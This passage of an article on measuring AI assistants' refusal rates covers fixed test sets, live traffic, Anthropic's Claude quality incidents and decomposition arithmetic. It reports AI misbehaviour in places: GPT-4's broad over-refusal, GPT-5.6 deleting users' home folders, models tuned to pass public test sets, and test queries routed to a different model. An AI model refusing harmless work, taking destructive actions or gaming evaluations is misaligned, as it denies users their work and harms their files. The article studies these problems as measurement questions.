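Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the model's behaviour had changed but the study gave no evidence of lost ability. In the version they examined, every number in the mathematics test was prime. The March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite", so a change in guessing looked like a large loss of skill. The coding test failed programs that had extra formatting marks around them. When the researchers removed such text, GPT-4 scored 52% in March and 70% in June.

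Narayanan and Kapoor did not criticise the sensitive questions, and a refusal is behaviour in any case. But those questions have the same weakness as a test of identifying primes in which every number is prime. If every request is harmful, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. GPT-4 seems to have become more reluctant in general, since the share of opinion-poll questions it answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. The sensitive questions therefore can't show whether it had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

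### Sorting the requests in advance

AI Watchman has the opposite limitation. Because it uses only encyclopedia text, it can detect over-refusal but not under-refusal. A set of requests sorted in advance into harmful and harmless gives a separate rate for each error.

Someone has to label the requests, but only once. After that, a person or a model only needs to decide whether each reply is a refusal. An audit sample of real conversations needs new labels every time, because the requests are new.

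Labels can still go out of date, as some would have when Anthropic began letting Claude Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code. After a policy change like this, the operator should relabel the affected requests and recalculate earlier results, or the change will look like a rise in under-refusal. Dual-use requests on which careful people disagree are best kept in a separate group.

The two rates describe the test requests, not ordinary traffic. Operators have good reason to include many borderline requests, because those are the most likely to reveal a change. But an assistant that wrongly refuses 10% of them may refuse far less than 1% of its users' harmless requests.

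### Testing through one channel

Most researchers test through an API, the interface that programs use, but most people use a website or an app. In October 2025, *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) sent the same 100 sensitive statements both ways to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Two of the paper's authors and two language models then judged which reply in each pair was more moderated, a term that covers warnings and evasions as well as refusals.

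| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

The evidence that websites refuse more than APIs is weak. The paper concludes that websites are consistently stricter, and all the judges' counts fit that conclusion, but only Claude Haiku's are too lopsided to be chance. On ChatGPT, Claude Haiku agreed with the human judges about moderation only 14% of the time. The evidence that the two channels behave differently is stronger, since ChatGPT's replies averaged 2,752 characters on the website and 1,389 through the API.

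Settings can also change in only one channel. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok on X received a version with an altered system prompt. A test through the API would probably have missed these changes, because X's system prompt is not part of an API request.

Refusals may also depend on where a request comes from. In a larger study, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models, using 1,118 sensitive statements, 13 languages and connections through 12 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused or deflected more than 50% of statements about German politics when the connection came from India, about 35% when it came from Germany and about 29% when it came from Brazil. They did not repeat each query, but the gap between India and Brazil is too large to be chance.

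The country averages are less reliable. Russia had the highest, at 33.0% against 29.8% overall, but the OpenAI and Gemini models were not available there. A different mix of models could have raised Russia's average even if each model treated every country alike.

An operator can avoid many of these problems by sending the set from several countries, through the same website, filters and system prompt that users get. Outsiders find this harder. Lipphardt and colleagues tried to automate their tests of the websites, but the sites blocked the automated tests, so the team had to enter the statements by hand.

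### How a prompt set ages

A method of counting refusals can stop working even if the requests stay the same. Li and colleagues found that 72% of GPT-4o's bare refusals were identical, whereas newer models vary their wording. AI Watchman needed an almost entirely new list of refusal phrases for GPT-5. With the old list, it would have missed many refusals and overstated the drop. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that a language model detected refusals better than a keyword search did. Operators should keep old replies and grade them again whenever the method changes, so that the whole series is graded the same way.

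A model may also learn to handle the test requests without handling other requests any better. AI Watchman's requests are public, so developers could include them in training data, deliberately or not. An operator's own engineers might adjust the model until it passes the set. A dishonest provider could also recognise unusual test queries and send them to a different model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns.

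Keeping the set private and making its requests resemble ordinary ones reduces these risks. The set will still become less representative as people find new uses for the assistant and new ways to attack it. The operator can add new requests gradually and run them alongside the old ones for a while, because replacing the set all at once could look like a change in the model.

### Comparing fixed requests with live traffic

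Neither live traffic nor a fixed set of requests is enough on its own to track refusals. The refusal rate in live traffic can change because the users changed or because the assistant did, and a fixed set covers only a small part of what people ask.

| Refusal rate in live traffic | Refusal rate on fixed requests | First explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Stays the same | The user mix changed |
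| Stays the same | Changes | The assistant changed on requests that are rare in traffic |
| Changes | Changes in the same direction | The assistant became stricter or laxer |

If the refusal rate rises in live traffic but not on the repeated requests, the assistant may still have changed on subjects or in channels that those requests don't cover. The operator can check by sending a sample of recently refused live requests to an older version, several times each. If the older version also refuses them, the assistant probably hasn't become stricter, and the users have probably changed.

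If only the fixed rate changes, the operator should repeat the test to rule out chance and then look at which requests caused the change. GPT-5's new refusals about abortion affected two pages out of 3,121, so a similar change might go unnoticed in live traffic but still matter to the people who ask about that subject. A change in the user mix can also hide a change in the assistant, for example if the assistant becomes stricter while fewer people make harmful requests.

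If the assistant starts refusing fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones, the two changes could offset each other, as in the constructed example at the beginning. The overall refusal rate could then stay flat both in live traffic and on a repeated set of requests. Sorting the set into harmful and harmless requests and measuring each group's refusal rate would reveal both changes.

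## User reports in two Claude quality incidents

A fixed set of test requests can reveal only the faults it tests for. Users make many other requests, and some of them report what goes wrong. In 2025 and 2026, their reports led Anthropic to faults in Claude that the company's own tests had missed. Both incidents concerned quality, mostly in programming, rather than safety. They still show how well reports work when users have strong reasons to send them, because Anthropic published the dates of each fault and described how reports helped and where they fell short.

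### Three server faults, August to September 2025

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), Anthropic's account of the first incident, describes three overlapping faults in the systems that serve Claude. Customers reach Claude through Anthropic's own services or through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, and the model runs on three kinds of chip.

| Fault | Effect | Began | Main fix | Days |
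|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September | 30 |
| Wrong setting on one kind of chip | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code | 25 August | 2 September | 8 |
| Bug in the step that picks the next word | Worse answers from Haiku 3.5 and probably other models | 25 August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 10 and 18 |

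The first fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made it far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

Some users had complained in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to tell apart from the normal ups and downs of user feedback. A little algebra shows why. If a fault affects a share *a* of traffic and makes the affected users *k* times as likely to complain, then

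complaints after ÷ complaints before = 1 + *a*(*k* − 1)

If affected users are five times as likely to complain as other users, a fault in 0.8% of traffic raises complaints by about 3%, which nobody would notice, while a fault in 16% of traffic raises them by 64%.

By late August, complaints had become frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to investigate. They jumped on 29 August, the day of a seemingly routine server change. Engineers did not immediately connect the two, and the company had no clear way to match reports to its recent changes.

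Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A test that checks only whether the finished program runs can miss a mistake that Claude later corrects, although a user watching the screen will have seen it. The bug in how Claude picked words also made the same prompt work in one request and fail in the next, so an engineer who tried a user's prompt might well get a good answer.

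Anthropic's privacy rules made it harder for engineers to read the conversations that had gone wrong, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, as the company acknowledges in a passage Willison quotes. A user's report therefore both alerted Anthropic to a problem and gave engineers permission to examine the conversation. If 5,000 conversations go wrong and users submit 1% of them, engineers get 50 to study, and those 50 will over-represent whatever annoys people most.

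Reports became more useful once engineers knew what to look for. After undoing the faulty change for Haiku 3.5, they noticed that complaints about Opus 3 matched the same bug, and they undid the change for that model eight days later. Anthropic thanks users in *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, for detailed reports that helped it isolate the first two faults it resolved.

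### Three changes to Claude Code, March to April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints in the second incident to three changes to Claude Code, not to the underlying models.

| Change | What went wrong | Began | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude thinks for less time by default | It seemed less intelligent | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
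| The program clears old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | Claude kept forgetting why it was doing things | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction limits the length of messages | Worse code | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

For the first change, the 34 days in the last column include time Anthropic spent deciding whether the complaints justified a reversal, so the column doesn't measure how long users need to expose a fault. Anthropic made this change on purpose, because long thinking sometimes made the program look frozen. Its tests had already shown slightly worse results at the lower setting, and a dialog told users about the change. When people complained, Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default. After more complaints, the company restored the old default.

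The second change contained a bug. The program was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back after a long break, but it kept clearing it at every turn. The code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, which doesn't happen in a test that runs without pauses. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug when staff tried to reproduce it. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

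The third change told Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final reply. Anthropic had found no problem with these limits in weeks of internal testing. While investigating the earlier complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation linked the word limits to a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

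Anthropic gives most of the credit for the investigation as a whole to people who used the program's /feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online. A reproducible example is much more useful to an engineer than a complaint that Claude "feels worse," because the engineer can change one thing after another until the example stops failing.

### Why the reports contradicted each other

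Each change in 2026 affected different users on different dates. In early April, a programmer who had set Claude to think for longer and worked without a break might have seen nothing wrong. Another might have come back from lunch to find that Claude had forgotten its plan, then had a good session the next morning. When pooled, such reports look like a general decline that comes and goes, even though each fault followed a fixed rule.

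The same thing had happened in 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company as describing a "confusing mix of reports". A routing fault had sent some requests to the wrong kind of server. At its worst, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests overall, but never more than 0.18% of those on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% of those on Google's. About 30% of the people using Claude Code during the fault had at least one message misrouted. Some of them were affected much more than others, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too.

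An operator can recover some of the pattern by recording the version, model, platform and session history with each report. Suppose 5% of sessions sit idle for over an hour, and the forgetting bug makes their users five times as likely to complain. Total complaints rise by 20%, but complaints from those sessions rise by 400%. To see this, the operator has to know which groups to compare, and few people would have thought to separate sessions by whether the user had taken a break.

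### Good at finding faults, poor at explaining them

Both incidents are strong reasons to listen to users. Millions of people use an assistant in ways no test team would list, and they notice faults nobody has thought to measure. After the 2025 incident, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on its live systems. Six months later, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported.

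Users were much less reliable about the cause. Many suspected that Anthropic was secretly weakening Claude to save computing power, which the company consistently denied. Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by its response. The two sides were partly arguing about different things, because evidence against the suspected cause is not evidence that Claude hadn't become worse.

Even a careful report can get the cause wrong. VentureBeat describes an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, published on 2 April. She argued that Claude had been thinking less since February and had begun to edit code before studying it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that a change in February had hidden Claude's reasoning from the display and the saved files, so she had probably mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning.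 He also said that on 9 February Claude had begun deciding for itself how long to think, which might have actually reduced its thinking. Laurenzo estimated that thinking had fallen 67% by late February. None of the three changes that Anthropic later blamed can explain that fall, since the earliest came in March. But she was right that something had gone wrong by the time she wrote.

The size of the problem was also hard to judge. On 12 April the company BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its benchmark. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first test had six tasks and the second had 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score had fallen from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be chance. Because the set of tasks had changed, the announced drop was weak evidence of a change in the model.

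These two incidents also make reports look more accurate than they usually are, because a company has more reason to publish a detailed account when the complaints prove right. OpenAI's response to complaints that its programming tool Codex was getting worse is a partial counterexample. The Codex team investigated and, in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), reported smaller problems and gradual shifts in behaviour, but no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) also raises the possibility that people get used to a model that once amazed them and start to notice its flaws.

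### When publicity produces more reports

The number of reports depends on how many users are dissatisfied and what share of them report it. Suppose 20,000 people are unhappy with an assistant in an ordinary week and 2% of them report it, so the operator receives 400 reports. If a widely shared post persuades 6% to report, the operator receives 1,200, although the assistant is as good as before. A tripling of reports could equally mean three times as many people are unhappy.

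The dates in April 2026 suggest that something like this happened. Screenshots of Laurenzo's analysis spread on X on 11 April, and BridgeMind made its claim the next day. According to Anthropic, the second problem ended on 10 April and the third began on 16 April, so none of the three was active while these posts were circulating.

The complaints could still be well founded. People were describing weeks of bad experience, and some were probably still running an older version of the program. According to VentureBeat, the list of changes for 7 April mentions business customers and people who pay through the API, so individual subscribers may have kept the lower setting for longer. Anthropic's two accounts don't say how many reports there were, so it is impossible to say how much of the increase came from publicity.

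Publicity also brought out reproducible examples that might otherwise not have been shared, and it made the complaints harder for Anthropic to ignore. An operator who uses the number of reports as a measurement should compare it with signals that don't depend on users choosing to complain, such as results on a fixed prompt set. Asking users when the trouble started also helps. If a thousand people write in on 12 April and most say it began in March, the spike shows when the problem was publicized.

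### Who would report an unsafe answer

A programmer whose code doesn't run can see the problem, knows it is a problem and wants it fixed. An operator hears about a fault only if all three are true of someone who can see the conversation, and for many unsafe answers at least one is not.

| What the assistant does | Does the user see a problem? | Does the user want it fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes code that fails | Usually | Yes |
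| Refuses a harmless request | Yes | Usually |
| Deletes the user's files | Yes | Yes |
| Gives poison instructions to someone who asked for them | Perhaps | Rarely |
| Confirms a user's false belief | Rarely | Rarely |
| Writes a convincing scam message for a fraudster | No | No |

The deleted files show that user reports can work for some safety problems. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, according to a statement by Thibault Sottiaux of its Codex team (quoted in Willison, 2026). This usually happened when users had given the model full access to their computers without the normal protections, and it deleted their home folder while trying to set up a temporary one. A few reports were enough to start an investigation because missing files are hard to confuse with ordinary dissatisfaction, and the people harmed were the users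 themselves.

Someone who wanted dangerous instructions has no such reason to complain, and may lose access by doing so. A user whose delusion Claude confirmed may be grateful, as the thumbs ratings suggest. The victim of a scam message never sees the conversation, so they can't use the report button under the reply, and they probably can't tell which assistant wrote the message, if any did.

Users may not report a harm, even one they would object to, if they aren't watching the assistant work. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, a Reddit user remarks that people notice a drop in quality when they work with the assistant directly, but that in an automated process it may stay hidden until several tasks later. As assistants do more work unattended, fewer people will be able to report a bad action when it happens.

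The share of unsafe answers that users report affects what an operator can conclude from receiving no reports. If users report a share *s* of unsafe answers, the chance that *N* unsafe answers produce no reports is (1 − *s*)^*N*, which falls below 5% when *N* reaches roughly 3/*s*. If users report 4% of the cases of some fault, receiving no reports makes it unlikely that there were more than about 75 cases. If they report only 0.1%, the limit is about 3,000.

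This formula requires an estimate of *s*. An operator could get one by having people judge a random sample of conversations, then counting how many of the unsafe answers had been reported by users. But if *s* is 0.1%, users would have reported only about one in a thousand unsafe answers, so even a rough estimate would take an enormous amount of labelling. The estimate would also apply to only one kind of harm, so an operator couldn't use the share for deleted files to estimate the share for poison instructions.

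Quality complaints can still be an indirect sign of a safety problem, because one fault may damage both quality and safety. The 2025 bug in how Claude chose words could discard the most likely next word. If that word would have begun a refusal, Claude might have started to answer instead. Anthropic mentions no such effect, and users who got an answer they wanted this way would have had little reason to report it. But users did complain about problems with Opus 3 that were consistent with the same bug, so a jump in quality complaints is a good reason to rerun the safety tests too.

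## A worked example: refusals rise while the user mix changes

The refusal rate can rise even when an assistant has become less strict. In the constructed example below, the assistant refuses a smaller share of sensitive requests, but its overall refusal rate rises because more people are making such requests. An operator can correct for this with simple arithmetic and no labels, but the arithmetic can't show whether the assistant has become less safe.

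### The total rises while one group's rate falls

An operator's AI assistant handles 100,000 conversations in each of two months, with one request per conversation. A classifier sorts the requests by topic into ordinary ones, such as recipes, and sensitive ones, such as questions about drugs or hacking. The labels do not show whether a request is harmful.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 95,000 | 92,000 |
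| Share of ordinary requests refused | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Sensitive requests | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Share of sensitive requests refused | 30% | 24% |
| **All refusals** | **1,975** | **2,380** |
| **Refusal rate** | **1.975%** | **2.38%** |

The refusal rate rises by about a fifth. An operator who saw only the last row might loosen the assistant's rules, even though the assistant already refuses fewer sensitive requests than before.

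Demographers have the same problem with death rates. One country can have a higher death rate than another because its people die younger or because more of them are old. Evelyn Kitagawa's 1955 method, which Paglino (2026) calls classic in *The groupwise decomposition*, separates the two causes. According to *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations*, the method works for any quantity that is the product of two others, one of which describes the make-up of a population. It can be used on the overall refusal rate because each group contributes its share of traffic multiplied by its own refusal rate.

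Let *c* be a group's share of traffic and *r* its refusal rate. Then

change in refusal rate = sum of (change in *r* × average *c*) + sum of (change in *c* × average *r*)

where each sum runs over the groups and each average is the midpoint of the two months. The first sum is the part due to different treatment of each group, and the second is the part due to the user mix.

| Group | Due to refusal rates | Due to the user mix |
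|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 × 93.5% = 0 | −3 points × 0.5% = −0.015 |
| Sensitive | −6 points × 6.5% = −0.39 | +3 points × 27% = +0.81 |
| **Total, in points** | **−0.39** | **+0.795** |

The two totals add up to the observed rise of 0.405 points. The change in the mix alone would have raised the refusal rate by almost twice that much, but the assistant refused sensitive requests less often, which offset part of the increase.

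A simpler method is reweighting, which applies one month's refusal rates to another month's mix. With Month 1's mix, Month 2's refusal rate would have been 95% × 0.5% + 5% × 24% = 1.675%. A chart that used Month 1's mix throughout would show a fall from 1.975% to 1.675%.

That is a fall of 0.30 points, while Kitagawa's method gives 0.39, and both figures are valid. With Month 2's mix, the fall would be 0.48 points, from 2.86% to 2.38%, and Kitagawa's figure is the average of 0.30 and 0.48. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* describes another version of her method, with a separate term for the interaction between the two changes. In this example, that version gives −0.30 points for refusal rates, +0.885 for the mix and −0.18 for the interaction. An operator can use any of these versions but should use the same one every month.

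It is better to report the parts in points than as percentages of the total. In this example they would be −96% and +196%, which few readers would understand. *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk*, a study of a maternity centre in Kazakhstan, withdrew an earlier statement that about 95% of an improvement came from one component. The calculation had ignored the two components' opposite signs.

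In the same study, the estimated effect of the change in the mix of birthweights depended on the dates compared. Between 2015 and 2025 it slightly raised mortality, by 0.45 deaths per 1,000, but it lowered mortality by 0.91 when the comparison used groups of several years. An operator should likewise repeat the calculation over longer periods before blaming the user mix for a change between two particular months.

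The method can also reveal a change in refusals that a shift in the user mix has partly hidden. *Epidemiological shift in age distribution of dengue in Thailand, 2005–2024* applies the method to a rise in dengue of about 25 cases per 100,000 people. Higher risk at each age raised the rate by 44, but the ageing of the population lowered it by 19, because dengue is more common among the young.

### How quickly real traffic changes

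Real traffic can change faster than in this example, where sensitive requests rise from 5% to 8% within a month. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) divided WildChat's English requests from April 2023 to May 2024 into 12 periods and compared samples using MAUVE, a score that is close to 1 when two collections of text are hard to tell apart. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other. Samples from different periods averaged 0.54, and scores were lower for periods further apart in time.

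Much of WildChat's later change came from automated traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson looked for conversations that shared their first 500 characters with at least 99 others. They found 774 such templates, which accounted for 39% of the collection. The most common opened about 200,000 conversations and told the model to play a character called Zexy in a group chat for players of the game Blockman Go. Nine of the ten most common templates arrived in intense bursts after September 2024.

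A single program can therefore distort the refusal rate. Suppose an assistant refuses 2,000 of 100,000 requests, and then a program sends another 25,000 harmless requests built from one template. If the assistant answers them, the refusal rate falls from 2% to 1.6%. If a filter mistakes the template for an attack and blocks every copy, the rate rises to 21.6%. Operators can find such bursts by counting repeated openings, but this won't find all of them. When Hicke and Tomlinson removed the templates, WildChat's spikes shrank by more than half but did not disappear.

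The way people use mainstream products changes too. Between April and September 2024, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of the tasks people gave Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Most of the shift came from new users, who wanted different things than earlier users did. Individual users hardly changed their habits.

An easy check is to compare refusal rates among people who used the assistant in both months. Established users tend to keep their habits, so a rise among them is more likely to come from a change in the assistant. The check is imperfect because it leaves out people who stopped using the assistant after a refusal.

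WildChat also contains a real case of a refusal rate rising without a change of model. *RAW* reports that the refusal rate of one fixed version of GPT-4-Turbo, from November 2023, rose from 8.4% that month to 25.4% in March 2024, in traffic that OpenAI's moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky. The rate at which users sent another message after getting an answer stayed between 36% and 41%, so it did not reveal the change.

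Kireyev attributes the rise in refusals to changes in the requests. He found that adding the date to a statistical model that already used each request's text and risk score hardly improved its predictions of which requests GPT-4-Turbo would refuse. If the assistant had become stricter about the same requests, the date should have improved the predictions.

That is good evidence but not proof, because the text of a request can reveal its date. In the three largest WildChat sets he studied, between 85% and 96% of closely matched requests came from the same month. If a particular template appears only in March, a statistical model can't separate the effect of the template's content on refusals from the effect of something else that changed in March. Sending the same requests in both months would have avoided this problem.

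Kireyev also compared three versions of GPT-4 on requests with similar risk scores, which holds the mix roughly constant. In the riskiest tenth, the March 2023 version refused 11% of requests, the November 2023 version 42%, and the January 2024 version 26%. Differences this large probably come from the models, although requests with the same score can still differ in content.

### Two explanations for the same figures

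Reweighting shows that the assistant in the constructed example refused a smaller share of sensitive requests in Month 2, but it doesn't show why. The sensitive group contains both harmful requests, such as how to poison a neighbour, and harmless ones, such as which household products are poisonous to a dog.

Suppose half of the sensitive requests in Month 1 were harmful, and the assistant refused 50% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. That gives the observed refusal rate of 30%. The table shows two ways the rate could have fallen to 24%.

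| | Month 1 | Month 2, same model | Month 2, laxer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of sensitive requests | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| Harmful requests refused | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| Harmless sensitive requests refused | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Sensitive requests refused** | **30%** | **24%** | **24%** |
| **Overall refusal rate** | **1.975%** | **2.38%** | **2.38%** |
| **Overall thumbs-down rate** | **0.569%** | **0.583%** | **0.583%** |
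| Harmful requests answered | 1,250 | 1,400 | 2,480 |

An operator without labels can see only the three rows in bold, which are identical for the two versions of Month 2. The model is unchanged in one version, but in the other it answers almost twice as many harmful requests as in Month 1.

The same figures could even come from a better model. If only 30% of sensitive requests were harmful, and the assistant refused 66% of those and 6% of the harmless ones, it would again refuse 24% of sensitive requests. Many other combinations would also produce that rate, as was true of the overall refusal rate.

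Dividing the sensitive requests into narrower topics would remove only some of the uncertainty, as with Anthropic's topic-by-topic check of Claude's ratings. Reweighting by harmfulness would require labeling the requests first. Researchers who use Kitagawa's method to study deaths face a similar limit. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer’s disease* warns that the decomposition is arithmetic and doesn't by itself identify a mechanism.

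Thumbs ratings don't help either. If 4% of refused users and 0.5% of the others press thumbs-down, as assumed in the table, the number of thumbs-down rises from about 569 to 583 per 100,000 conversations. Chance could easily produce a rise this small, and the rise is the same in both versions because both contain 2,380 refusals.

Ratings would differ slightly if users reacted to whether the assistant was right. Suppose 6% of wrongly refused users press thumbs-down, as do 5% of rightly refused users and 0.2% of users who get a harmful answer they wanted. The laxer model would then receive about four fewer thumbs-down per 100,000 conversations than the unchanged one. Even if an operator could detect such a small difference, it would make the less safe model look better.

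The model answers 150 more harmful requests in Month 2 than in Month 1 because users send more of them. The operator may therefore need stronger safeguards even though the model has not changed.

### Finding out which explanation is right

A fixed set of test prompts, sorted in advance into harmful and harmless requests, can help distinguish an unchanged model from a laxer one. The assistant would refuse about the same share of the harmful requests as before if the model is unchanged, and a smaller share if it has become laxer.

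The operator could instead label an audit sample from each month. By the earlier sample-size formula, it would need about 275 harmful requests per month for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 38%. A fixed set of requests of similar difficulty would not have to be larger than that, and could be smaller if the assistant treats most of the requests consistently.

Most of the reviewer's time goes to finding the 275 harmful requests. Only 2.5% of all conversations in Month 1 contain one, so a reviewer who sampled from all traffic would have to read about 11,000 conversations, which would take about 370 hours at two minutes each. Sampling only from the sensitive group reduces this to about 550 conversations, or 18 hours. If the harmful share of that group had fallen to 35% in Month 2, the reviewer would need to read about 790 conversations for that month. The operator should also label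 some ordinary conversations, because the topic classifier will put some harmful requests in the wrong group.

Reviewers might be tempted to read only refusals, which are easy to find in the logs, but those are the less informative conversations.

| Conversations the reviewer reads | Harmful share, Month 1 | Month 2, same model | Month 2, laxer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused sensitive requests | 83% | 73% | 79% |
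| Answered sensitive requests | 36% | 23% | 41% |

The harmful share of refusals falls in both versions of Month 2, and the two results are only 6 points apart. The versions differ more in the harmful share of answered requests, which is where the extra unsafe answers appear. That share falls in one version and rises in the other, and the results are 18 points apart.

An audit sample can still mislead an operator about the cause. Suppose the assistant refuses 80% of blatant harmful requests and 20% of disguised ones. If the two kinds are equally common, it refuses 50% of harmful requests. If disguised requests grow to 70% of the total, it refuses 38%, the same rate as the laxer model, even though the assistant itself hasn't changed.

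The audit would correctly show that the assistant now answers a larger share of harmful requests. The fixed set would show no change, because its mix of blatant and disguised requests stays the same. An operator who saw only the audit might undo the latest update, even though it had done no harm. From both results, the operator would know that undoing the update won't help and that the assistant needs to get better at recognising disguised requests.

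### When refusals change who the users are

The operator's own refusal policy can also change the user mix. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from LM Arena to estimate how refusals affect which model people choose and whether they make risky requests. Companies that keep their models private gave better answers and had larger market shares, but they also refused more, which let weaker open-source models compete for people with risky requests.

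Kireyev and Vitorino used a statistical model to infer this from votes and did not follow people from one assistant to another. But if they are right, a company that becomes stricter will lose some of the users it refuses, and its refusal rate will then fall without any further change to the assistant.

Suppose an update makes the assistant refuse 50% of sensitive requests instead of 30%. Each user sends one request a month, always of the same kind. One in five refused users never returns, nobody else leaves, and no new users arrive.

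| | Users with ordinary requests | Users with sensitive requests | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month before the update | 95,000 | 5,000 | 1.98% |
| First month after it | 95,000 | 5,000 | 2.98% |
| Three months later | 94,715 | 3,645 | 2.33% |
| Six months later | 94,431 | 2,657 | 1.85% |

The refusal rate ends up lower than it was before the update because almost half of the people with sensitive requests have left, including many whose requests were harmless. The assistant is still as strict as it was on the day the update came out. An operator might wrongly conclude from the lower rate that the update had caused a temporary problem that was now solved.

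Reweighting to the user mix from before the update would reveal this, because the adjusted rate would stay at 2.98%. Kitagawa's method would attribute the whole fall after the first month to the user mix. The arithmetic would be correct, but it wouldn't mean that the operator had nothing to do with the fall.

The strength of this effect in practice is uncertain. *RAW* found that refusals by several models made people more likely to leave a conversation, but it did not measure whether they stopped using the product. The paper cites research on a banking chatbot in which a single failure to make progress preceded about 45% of long-term departures. Some of those customers may have left for other reasons, and someone with a banking problem may react differently from someone who wants a violent story.

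Refused users could also stay and learn which requests to avoid, which would lower the refusal rate even if no one left. Hicke and Tomlinson did not study refusals, but they found that Copilot users have stable habits, which makes such learning less likely to be the main effect. The rate might even rise for a while if refused users keep resending the same request, as many GPT-3.5 users did.

Conversely, an assistant that becomes laxer than its competitors may attract people whom the others refuse. In the constructed example, the assistant may have started refusing fewer harmful requests in the same month that sensitive requests grew from 5% to 8% of traffic. The growth may have come from people who heard that it would now answer them. If so, the decomposition would still attribute 0.795 points to the user mix, even though the update had also caused the mix to change. The refusal rate would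 have risen because the assistant had become less strict.
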